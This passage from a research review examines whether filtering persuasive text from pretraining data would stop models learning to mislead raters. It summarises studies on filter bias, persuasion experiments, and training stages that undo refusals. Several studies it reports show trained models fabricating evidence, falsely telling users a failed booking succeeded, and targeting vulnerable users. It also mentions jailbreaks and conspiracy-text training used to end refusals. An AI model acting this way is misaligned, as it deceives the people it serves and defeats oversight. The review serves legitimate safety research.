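The middle filter removed 43 per cent of the documents and barely affected how well the model predicted inoffensive text. That is encouraging for a persuasion filter, which would also have to remove a lot. The strictest filter did more damage. It discarded 78 per cent of the corpus, although only 0.6 per cent of documents had scored 0.5 or more, so most of what it removed was probably harmless. The model's accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent, and its overall prediction error was about the same as that of an unfiltered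 model a third of its size.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting text about every group that Welbl and colleagues examined, but the averages don't show that the effect was greatest for marginalised groups. Of the ethnic groups compared, error increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. The unfiltered model also predicted text about male and female actors about equally well, but the filtered model did worse on text about the women.

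Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced this kind of bias to the labels. They made the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less offensive by further training or by steering it away from text that a classifier rated as offensive, but they did not filter a pretraining corpus. One steering method doubled the model's perplexity, another measure of how badly it predicts text, on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English, and more than quadrupled it on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues give two reasons. The people who label training examples often do not know African American English and mistake it for rudeness. Many abusive comments are also aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the name of a group with abuse.

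A persuasion classifier could pick up similar associations. A filter that mistook rudeness for manipulation, as GPT-4 Turbo often did with film dialogue, would probably remove the same dialects that the toxicity filters did. An annotator from another background might also label the way preachers, street traders and union organisers speak as manipulative. The weapons filters caused little measurable loss of general ability, but they targeted technical text such as virology papers, which few communities' speech resembles.

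Newer filters have not solved the problem. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and identified eight ways developers try to keep harmful text out. Most developers had not published the code they used, and recent reports tended to describe it only vaguely. The researchers therefore ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed.

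The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men from the same part of the world. The list used for C4, for example, removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Some of this gap was intended, since the Western women whose mentions these filters removed most were pornographic actors. But another list, meant to catch hate speech, often flagged sentences for containing the words "married to".

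The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. One classifier flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that another had flagged. A general quality filter, which kept pages resembling Wikipedia, left in more than nine tenths of the sentences that the other filters flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models on the filtered data, so their study does not show how much removing this text would affect a model.

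### Removing whole genres

Even a filter that made no mistakes would remove text that had other uses. One way to estimate this loss is to train models with and without a whole genre. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) came close to this for persuasive text in *Register Always Matters*. They took English web pages that a classifier had sorted by register and trained a separate model with 1.71 billion weights on each register, for about 100 billion tokens. They tested the models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge, science, everyday reasoning and social situations.

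| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unsorted mixture of all registers | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of people and things | 45.2% |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 44.7% |
| Narrative, mostly news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on advertisements did badly on every test, and on one set of science questions it did worse than random guessing. The model trained on opinion did almost as well as those trained on much drier material. A model trained on a mixture of instructions and descriptions scored 46.6 per cent, and adding opinion to the mixture raised this to 47.5. The improvement was clearest on questions about general knowledge and common sense, perhaps because people who argue for something often spell out reasons that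 other writers leave unsaid.

This suggests that the two largest bodies of persuasive text differ in value. Deleting sales pages might lower a model's scores on such tests only a little, while deleting reviews, sermons and opinion pieces might lower them noticeably. However, Myntti and colleagues never removed advertisements from a mixture or added them to one. A model trained only on advertisements may do badly even if a small amount of advertising would help a model trained on other text as well. They also kept the total amount of text the same, so adding opinion meant using less of everything else. They trained only one model on each mixture, so some of the 0.9-point gain could be chance.

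Fiction is harder to judge. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) studied its effect in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* for Norway's government, which wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. They pretrained a model with 7 billion weights on a corpus without publishers' books and newspapers, then trained copies of it for 10,000 more steps, each on a different kind of copyrighted text, such as newspapers, non-fiction or about 117,000 works of fiction. On 28 Norwegian tasks, books and newspapers tended to improve the models, but fiction seemed to make them worse.

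That evidence suggests that removing the novels would not hurt performance on the tasks tested, which covered skills such as translation, summarising, grammar and factual knowledge. None of the tasks was designed to test whether a model understood a character's motives or could write a good story. The experiment also added fiction at the end of training, which may have different effects from leaving it out from the start. If the extra steps were as large as those in pretraining, the model would have trained on the same novels several times, and the repetition could have caused some of the harm.

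Such results depend heavily on the tests. Newspapers helped the Norwegian models, but news articles produced one of the weakest English models in the experiment by Myntti and colleagues. The model trained on lyrics came last, but the researchers point out that none of their tests involved writing a poem.

### Abilities that persuasive text may teach

The evidence is strongest for the ability to understand why people act as they do. In Myntti and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on narrative and on opinion did well on questions about social situations, such as how someone is likely to react to what another person has done. This is consistent with models learning about motives from text in which people argue or describe one another. But scores on that test rose by at most about three percentage points between the first check and the end of training, so it is a poor measure of how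 much a model has learned. The narrative text also came mostly from news and blogs, which rarely follow a person's thoughts as closely as a novel does.

Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge writing from models with and without safeguards against offensive language, including filtering. The judges found hardly any difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the text was, or in how well it continued the prompt. A filter can therefore remove a lot of text without making a model inarticulate. A persuasion filter would probably weaken a model at other tasks, such as writing a wedding speech or a compelling job application, but none of these studies tested them.

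None of them tested negotiation either. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a landlord to repair a damp wall. To be useful, the chatbot has to predict the landlord's excuses and suggest replies. Most of the text it could learn this from, such as accounts of haggling or letters of complaint, would count as persuasive under almost any definition.

A filter that went by wording could remove the vaccine leaflets that health services write for worried parents, because they often mention frightening risks and appeal to the authority of doctors. A model trained on the filtered data might still know from medical papers how well a vaccine works, but it could be less useful because it had read few such leaflets. Dodge and colleagues showed that a filter can delete medical text that nobody meant to remove, but they did not measure the effect on a model's answers.

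A model also needs to recognise persuasion when other people use it. An assistant that reads its user's email should notice when a message claiming to be from the bank is a scam. It may also have to resist manipulation, since a web page could contain text meant to persuade it to hand over the user's password. The nearest evidence comes from research on toxic text. Welbl and colleagues built a detector of offensive language on their most strictly filtered model, and its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a similar result from Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying it.

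If the same is true of persuasion, a filter meant to protect raters from a model could leave the model and its users easier to fool. But the loss of 0.05 in F1 was modest, and a developer could try to make up for it by training the finished model on labelled scams. This would restore some of the know-how the filter removed, although the developer could at least choose the examples.

### Attack and defence in computer security

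Computer security falls between weapons and persuasion. Text about it is technical and has its own vocabulary, so a filter could find much of it. But people who defend computers need to know how attacks work. On some websites, for example, an intruder can type a command into the search box and make the database run it. A programmer who doesn't understand this attack may build a site that allows it, and a model that had never read about it could make the same mistake in code it wrote for thousands of people.

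In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give hacking and defence against it as an example of closely linked harmful and beneficial abilities. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit the harmful ability without also limiting the beneficial one. They also ask whether removing text about one subject can have large, unintended effects on a model's ability in another. Nobody can yet predict such effects reliably.

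A security filter could at least try to keep explanations of a flaw while removing finished programs that exploit it. The two look different, and turning an explanation into a working program often takes considerable skill. A persuasion filter could not separate explanations from usable material in this way, because a warning that quotes a fraudster's line also gives other fraudsters that line. People also need to recognise persuasion far more often than dangerous laboratory protocols, because almost everyone deals with salespeople, campaigners and the occasional swindler.

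### Could the same tools serve censors?

A government or company could also use these tools to remove political speech on purpose. *Position* argues that safety techniques work equally well for any goal, so a method that stops a model from giving out bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold historical facts or political opinions.

Its main example of filtering comes from China. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information from their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords, such as those related to subverting state power. The Communist Party's official newspaper has also been producing an approved collection of text for training models. The effects can spread to developers who don't want to censor anything. Western models have withheld information when users wrote in simplified Chinese, which *Position*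 attributes to the Chinese government's influence on the text available for training.

*Position* describes a libertarian view that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, are a kind of insurance for people living under repressive governments. A thorough pretraining filter would remove that insurance, because the model would not have the knowledge that a jailbreak is meant to extract.

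The best reply is that censors do not need safety researchers' help. *Position* acknowledges that a government can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. Filtering a pretraining corpus is also the most expensive form of control it considers, while changing a company's hidden instructions to its chatbot costs almost nothing. Giving up weapons filters would therefore sacrifice some protection against terrorists without hindering censors much. *Position* recommends that developers open their methods and data at least to independent auditors and that users have a choice of competing models, but it does not call for an end to this research.

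This reply works less well for persuasion filters. A classifier trained on virology papers would be useless for finding dissent, but one trained to recognise loaded language and appeals to fear would find plenty of it, because opposition pamphlets use both. A government would then have to do little more than choose which flagged documents to delete. Campaigning to change people's minds is also close to the centre of what freedom of expression protects, which hardly anyone would say of instructions for growing a pathogen. *Position* classes the use of these techniques to violate human rights, including freedom of expression, as clear misuse.

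A persuasion filter could bias a model politically even if its developer had no political aim. Governments often make their case in statistics and press releases, while their opponents rely more on speeches, open letters and slogans. A filter that applied the same standard of wording to every document could therefore remove more from one side than from the other. Nobody appears to have tested a persuasion filter for this, but a word list meant to remove offensive language from the C4 dataset also removed African American English at almost seven times the rate of White-aligned English.

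Independent auditors would also find a persuasion filter harder to check than a weapons filter, because supporters of rival parties would probably disagree about which deleted speeches were manipulative.

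## Would a model trained without persuasion texts still learn to persuade its raters?

A model trained without persuasion texts would probably still learn to persuade its raters, at least when simple tricks are enough. In experiments, much of chatbots' persuasive power came from the number of relevant claims they made, and a persuasion filter would leave the ability to make such claims mostly intact. Training on ratings also rewards any trick that works on raters, even if the model has never read about it. A filter might keep the model from discovering rarer tricks, or delay it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

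### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the model in each conversation to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

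They then compared models, training methods and instructions:

| Change | Effect on agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open-weight models) | +2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.59 |
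| Tailoring arguments to the individual | +0.43 |
| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open-weight models) | +0.26 (possibly chance) |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and, as far as the researchers could tell, differed only in post-training. If so, a change in post-training, with the same pretraining data, affected persuasion more than a tenfold increase in scale did.

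The researchers also tested techniques from the persuasion literature, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic conversation about personal experience. Both worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions.

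The claims did not have to be true. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled people. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI still changed participants' agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with transcripts and practice against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a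 control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion among humans and AI models. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the people did, so emphatic language did not explain its advantage.

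A model can learn facts about housing or immigration from news reports and encyclopaedias, and it can learn from textbooks how to explain them fluently. A filter aimed at manipulation would leave all of this material in the corpus. Even a filter that removed opinion pieces and speeches would leave most of the facts.

Every model in these experiments had gone through ordinary pretraining, so the results do not show that persuasion know-how is unimportant. Choosing which facts will persuade a particular listener may be a skill learned from persuasive text. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters with coaching, so the volume of claims explains its lead over people better than it explains its overall persuasiveness.

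Ratings also differ from political opinions, since a rater may be judging whether an answer is correct. But participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later, but a rater's approval only has to last until the rating is recorded.

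### Adding persuasiveness after pretraining

If a filter did make a model less persuasive, someone could try to restore the ability with further training, for example by using the selection method in the table. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the scoring model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of a model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as the older GPT-4o's. The chatbot did not have to learn anything about persuasion, because the scoring model only chose among replies the chatbot could already write.

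In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained the chatbot itself, starting with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make text more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, which ended the refusals. They then trained one copy further on arguments for various claims. Each of 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. A control group read neutral texts, and the rest read texts written by one of the models.

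The copy trained on arguments changed readers' attitudes more than the model trained only on conspiracy material, by a modest 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison model was trained on conspiracy websites and may have written unusually poor arguments as a result. Training on better arguments might have repaired some of that damage instead of adding a new ability. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones, even though GPT-4 had been told to persuade and had information about each reader. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues had also found no clear benefit from training on persuasive conversations, although their starting models were ordinary chatbots.

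Training can also make a model try to persuade people more often. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used a single graphics processor to train a 7-billion-weight model on about 1,000 truthful arguments on harmless subjects. They then had it talk to simulated users who disagreed with various claims, without telling it to persuade them. It argued for conspiracy theories in 59 per cent of cases, up from 23 per cent before this training, and began to argue for a few plainly harmful claims it had never argued for. Chang and colleagues counted only attempts to persuade, so the model may have become more inclined to persuade without becoming better at it.

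These experiments show that later training can draw out or redirect abilities a model already has. None of them started with a filtered model, so they cannot show how much training a model without those abilities would need to learn them.

### Evidence that models learn to mislead raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on approval makes people worse at judging its answers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often raters approved wrong ones.

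| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

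On the question task, the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. On the programming task, they wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer obvious errors. Raters checked these programs with a few simple tests, and even wrong programs often passed them all. A persuasion filter would not target the text that taught the models to write code like this.

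Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the setup exaggerated the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. They estimate that this left the model without enough information to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

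They repeated the version that used general chatbot ratings, but gave both models the full passages and switched to the newer Llama 3.1. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original setup accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose. They then cut the passages again but kept Llama 3.1. Accuracy hardly improved as the reward rose, but it did not fall. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but may not fully explain why the original model learned to game its reward.

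Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and did not have people judge the new answers, so nobody knows whether raters would have approved more wrong answers from the repaired model. They also found that the training code cut short about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues defended the lack of information as realistic, since real raters often cannot check a long document either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary training pushes models to act on it.

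The dispute suggests that a model is most likely to exploit raters when it cannot get their approval by answering correctly. If so, giving models and raters better information might reduce exploitation more than removing books on rhetoric from the pretraining data.

Studies using other kinds of feedback have found similar problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, but the results don't show whether the misleading language caused the approval.

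In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied ratings from users instead of paid raters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

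At first, the chatbot behaved well in almost every case. Its training gave it no manipulative examples to copy and relied on random variation in its own answers, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a therapy task where only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from clues in the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else.

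The researchers wrote the rules by which these users rewarded bad behaviour, and the vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible. Real users may be harder to identify as vulnerable, or may reward bad behaviour less consistently. Because the chatbot had already been through ordinary pretraining, the experiment shows only that it did not need examples of manipulation during the later training. It may still have relied on what it had read about manipulation in pretraining.

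### The argument step by step

A model can exploit its raters if three conditions hold:

1. Raters make errors that lean in a particular direction.
2. The model sometimes writes text that triggers those errors.
3. Training rewards that text more than a better answer.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent judgements leaned in particular directions in two collections of ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A model could learn to exploit this kind of bias, whereas purely random errors would tend to cancel out over many ratings. Filtering the pretraining data cannot correct the bias, because it is in the ratings.

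A filter cannot change the reward either, because the reward model learns from the same ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions linking biased preference data to a trained model's drift towards uncritical agreement. To weaken this link, a developer would have to change how it collects ratings or trains the reward model.

A filter could still make a difference to the remaining factor, the text the model writes. But even a model that has never read a sales manual can learn to sound confident by trial and error, as in the tax question example.

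The best reply is that trial and error can reinforce only the tricks a model tries. Every model sometimes writes confident answers, but one trained without persuasion texts may hardly ever invent an elaborate trick, such as admitting a small mistake to make a larger false claim seem trustworthy. If that trick appears in one answer in a billion, a training run with ten million answers has only about a 1 per cent chance of producing it. A model that had read descriptions of the trick might use it in one answer in 10,000, so the same run would produce it about a thousand times, and the reward could reinforce it each time.

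A filter could have a lasting effect even on tricks that do appear. In a common form of RLHF, the developer penalises the model for moving too far from how it behaved at the start. If training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, then

odds of the trick after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

The odds are those of the model using the trick rather than answering the same question honestly, Δ is the extra reward the trick earns, β is the strength of the penalty, and e is about 2.718. Suppose the odds are 1 to 100 for an unfiltered model and 1 to 10,000 for a filtered one. If the extra reward multiplies the odds by 1,000, they become 10 to 1 for the unfiltered model and 1 to 10 for the filtered model, which still answers honestly more often. If the extra reward is large enough to multiply the odds by 100,000, both models use the trick more often than they answer honestly.

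These figures are invented, and real training may stop well short of this balance. But they show why a filter might work against rare tricks that bring a modest reward and fail against common or highly rewarded ones. With a weaker penalty or longer training, the filter might mainly delay when the model finds a trick, which would still be useful if training ended first.

It is unknown how far a filter would lower the starting odds. A model might infer the trick from scattered hints in other text or learn it from a prompt. Some indirect evidence suggests that pretraining matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same later training, a tenfold increase in scale made them 1.83 points more persuasive. Larger models may have absorbed more about people, but they also write and reason better. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective when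 training explores possible answers better, and knowledge of psychology might help a model explore. Neither study tested whether prior knowledge speeds up this search.

### A paired experiment

A direct test would start with two models of the same size, one pretrained on the original corpus and the other on a copy with persuasion texts filtered out. A third model, pretrained on a copy with the same amount of text removed at random from the same genres, would help to interpret the results. If this model were also less persuasive than the one trained on the original corpus, the cause might be a general loss of stories and opinion writing instead of the loss of persuasion know-how.

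All three models would then receive the same basic training in following instructions, without persuasive examples that might restore what the filter had removed. Next, the researchers would train them with the same reward model built from the ratings of people working under time pressure. The tasks would need known correct answers, and the models would need enough information to find them. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat the problem Chandna and colleagues identified.

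At regular intervals, new raters would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers could calculate how far the growth in approval had outrun the growth in correctness:

E(t) = [A(t) − A(0)] − [C(t) − C(0)]

A(t) is the share of answers that raters approve after t training steps, and C(t) is the share that are correct. If approval rose by 15 points and correctness by 5, E would be the difference, 10 points. Raters may also approve more answers because honest explanations have become clearer, so the researchers should measure how often raters approve wrong answers. Wen and colleagues measured this before and after training on questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in difficulty could not explain the result.

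If E rose equally fast in the filtered and unfiltered models, the filter would not have protected these raters. If the filtered model lagged and later caught up, the number of extra training steps it needed would measure the delay. If it stayed behind, the filter might have prevented some exploitation, as long as the model trained on randomly reduced text did not show the same gap. Training a separate copy of each model with rewards only for correct answers would show whether the filter had simply made the model slower to learn.

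The researchers would need to repeat the whole procedure several times, since differences between training runs could easily hide a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models with about 7 billion weights, so an experiment of that size is practical. But models that small might learn only simple tricks with or without the filter, so finding no difference between them would be weak evidence about more capable models, which could make better use of training text about human psychology.

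## Does filtering work on dispositions as it does on knowledge?

Filtering seems to work less reliably on dispositions (tendencies to behave in some way) than on knowledge. Removing toxic text from a pretraining corpus makes a model less likely to write such text, but in several experiments it also made the model harder to correct afterwards or easier to attack. Removing text about AI systems improved a model's choices in a behavioural test, but adding examples of good behaviour improved them much more. Nobody appears to have tried filtering out persuasion know-how. By analogy, a filter might remove particular facts about what persuades people, but it would probably leave much of the skill of persuading them. Its effect on a model's willingness to use that skill on raters is hard to predict.

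### A puzzle about toxic text

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering kept knowledge of dangerous biology out of a model, and that the effect lasted. This seems at first to conflict with experiments on toxic and other harmful text, in which filtered models that also received safety training were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones.

Researchers already knew that filtering out toxic text also made models worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that further training after pretraining reduced the filter's effects but did not eliminate them.

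Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a developer might do better to add toxic text to the pretraining data on purpose and correct the model later. They pretrained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of text from C4, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, and they trained two models on each mixture.

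Their idea depends on how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. For concept i, Li and colleagues define the overlap as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| for any other concept j

where v_i is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. E_i is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with others, a developer who pushes the model away from toxicity will disturb unrelated concepts too.

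The researchers first tested this in a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. In that space, some pair of patterns must overlap by at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Giving the network more examples of a rare pattern sharply reduced that pattern's overlap. Results from the billion-weight models were consistent with this. Simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with the most 4chan text than in the one trained with none.

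The researchers then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction for toxicity as it writes. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives each model's toxicity score, from 0 to 100, on one set of prompts and shows how badly it predicted ordinary web text.

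| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text | Prediction error, no 4chan text | Prediction error, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Asking for respectful answers in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
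| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model that had seen 4chan text was more toxic than the one that hadn't before correction, but less toxic after any of these corrections. The benefit peaked at about 10 per cent 4chan text, and above that, toxicity after steering rose again.

Steering also damaged the 4chan model more, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar prediction errors. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model did about equal damage. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on these prompts (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage under steering therefore depends partly on the prompts, although DPO worked much better on the 4chan model with both sets.

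### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing harmful text with presenting it differently. They used classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. They then trained every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, all the models refused almost every harmful request.

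The differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on school mathematics problems. The problems were harmless, but this training partly undid the refusals:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals of requests based on the most harmful text also added | 25.1% |
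| With lessons on why such requests are harmful also added | 20.0% |

The rewriting kept the facts but put them in a context that explained the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. In a further experiment, Maini and colleagues also tagged harmful passages during pretraining, which reduced compliance to about 8 per cent. Introducing the tag only after pretraining left compliance at about 30 per cent.

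Filtering alone made compliance five points worse, a small change compared with the improvement from the added text. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did badly because it had never seen harmful text and so had not learned how to respond to it.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of these models, one pretrained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. When they retrained both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model resisted only slightly better. Prompts that began with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests worked considerably better on the filtered model, even though the two models did about equally well on general tests. Circuit breaking, the safeguard they had also tested on biology, protected both models. O'Brien and colleagues caution that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

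### Two explanations

O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that filtering works only when the unwanted behaviour requires precise knowledge from a small part of the training data. A model can be rude, or try to comply with a harmful request, without such knowledge. They think Maini, Li and their colleagues may be right that, for dispositions like these, a model sometimes needs to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it reliably.

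They present this as speculation. It fits the results on biology and on toxic text, but those experiments also differed in model size, filters and attacks. Nobody appears to have compared filtering out knowledge with filtering out a disposition in a single experiment that kept everything else the same.

Rathi and Radford give a different explanation. In their experiments with medical text, a model that had learned little medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions. They suggest that it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it had not. This would not work for toxic text, which mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless training text.

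To test this explanation, they checked whether a simple classifier could sort medical text using the models' internal activity. The filtered models' activity was almost as useful as the unfiltered model's for telling medical text from other text. It was less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease, as one would expect if both subjects were unfamiliar to the filtered models.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a disposition that has its own vocabulary. Filtering should give little lasting control over such a disposition if precise knowledge is what matters, but it might work if unfamiliar words are what matter. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to some dispositions, including an AI system's tendency to act out stories about AI systems that misbehave.

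### Filtering text about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour. The team included Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology filtering, and used his unfiltered model for comparison. They trained a second model after using a word list to remove 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data, including most discussion of AI, along with passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained two more models on unfiltered text with about 1 per cent of artificial documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

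The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing an imaginary situation with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The researchers based some of the questions on articles and wrote the artificial documents to match those questions. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no matching documents.

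| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, article questions | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Even a crude filter on pretraining data can therefore change a model's dispositions. A model that ignored the content of the options would choose the bad one about half the time, so the unfiltered model showed no strong preference for misbehaviour. The filtered model clearly favoured the good option. Adding good examples worked much better, though, and filtering as well made little further difference.

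Tice and colleagues note that many of the good examples describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen few examples of AI systems facing such choices. This fits Maini and colleagues' view that a model needs to see harmful behaviour in a suitable context.

The differences shrank but did not disappear after every model had the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had seen good examples. The model that had seen extra bad behaviour now did better than the unfiltered one. This may be the same effect that Li and colleagues found with toxicity, which was easier to correct in models that had seen more of it.

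These results contradict O'Brien and colleagues' explanation less than they might seem to. O'Brien and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a filter's protection lasts when someone tries to undo it. Tice and colleagues mostly measured which option a model picked in a short test, and a model might act differently in a long task with real consequences. They also trained only one model on each version of the corpus.

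### "Broad" knowledge and "narrow" behaviour

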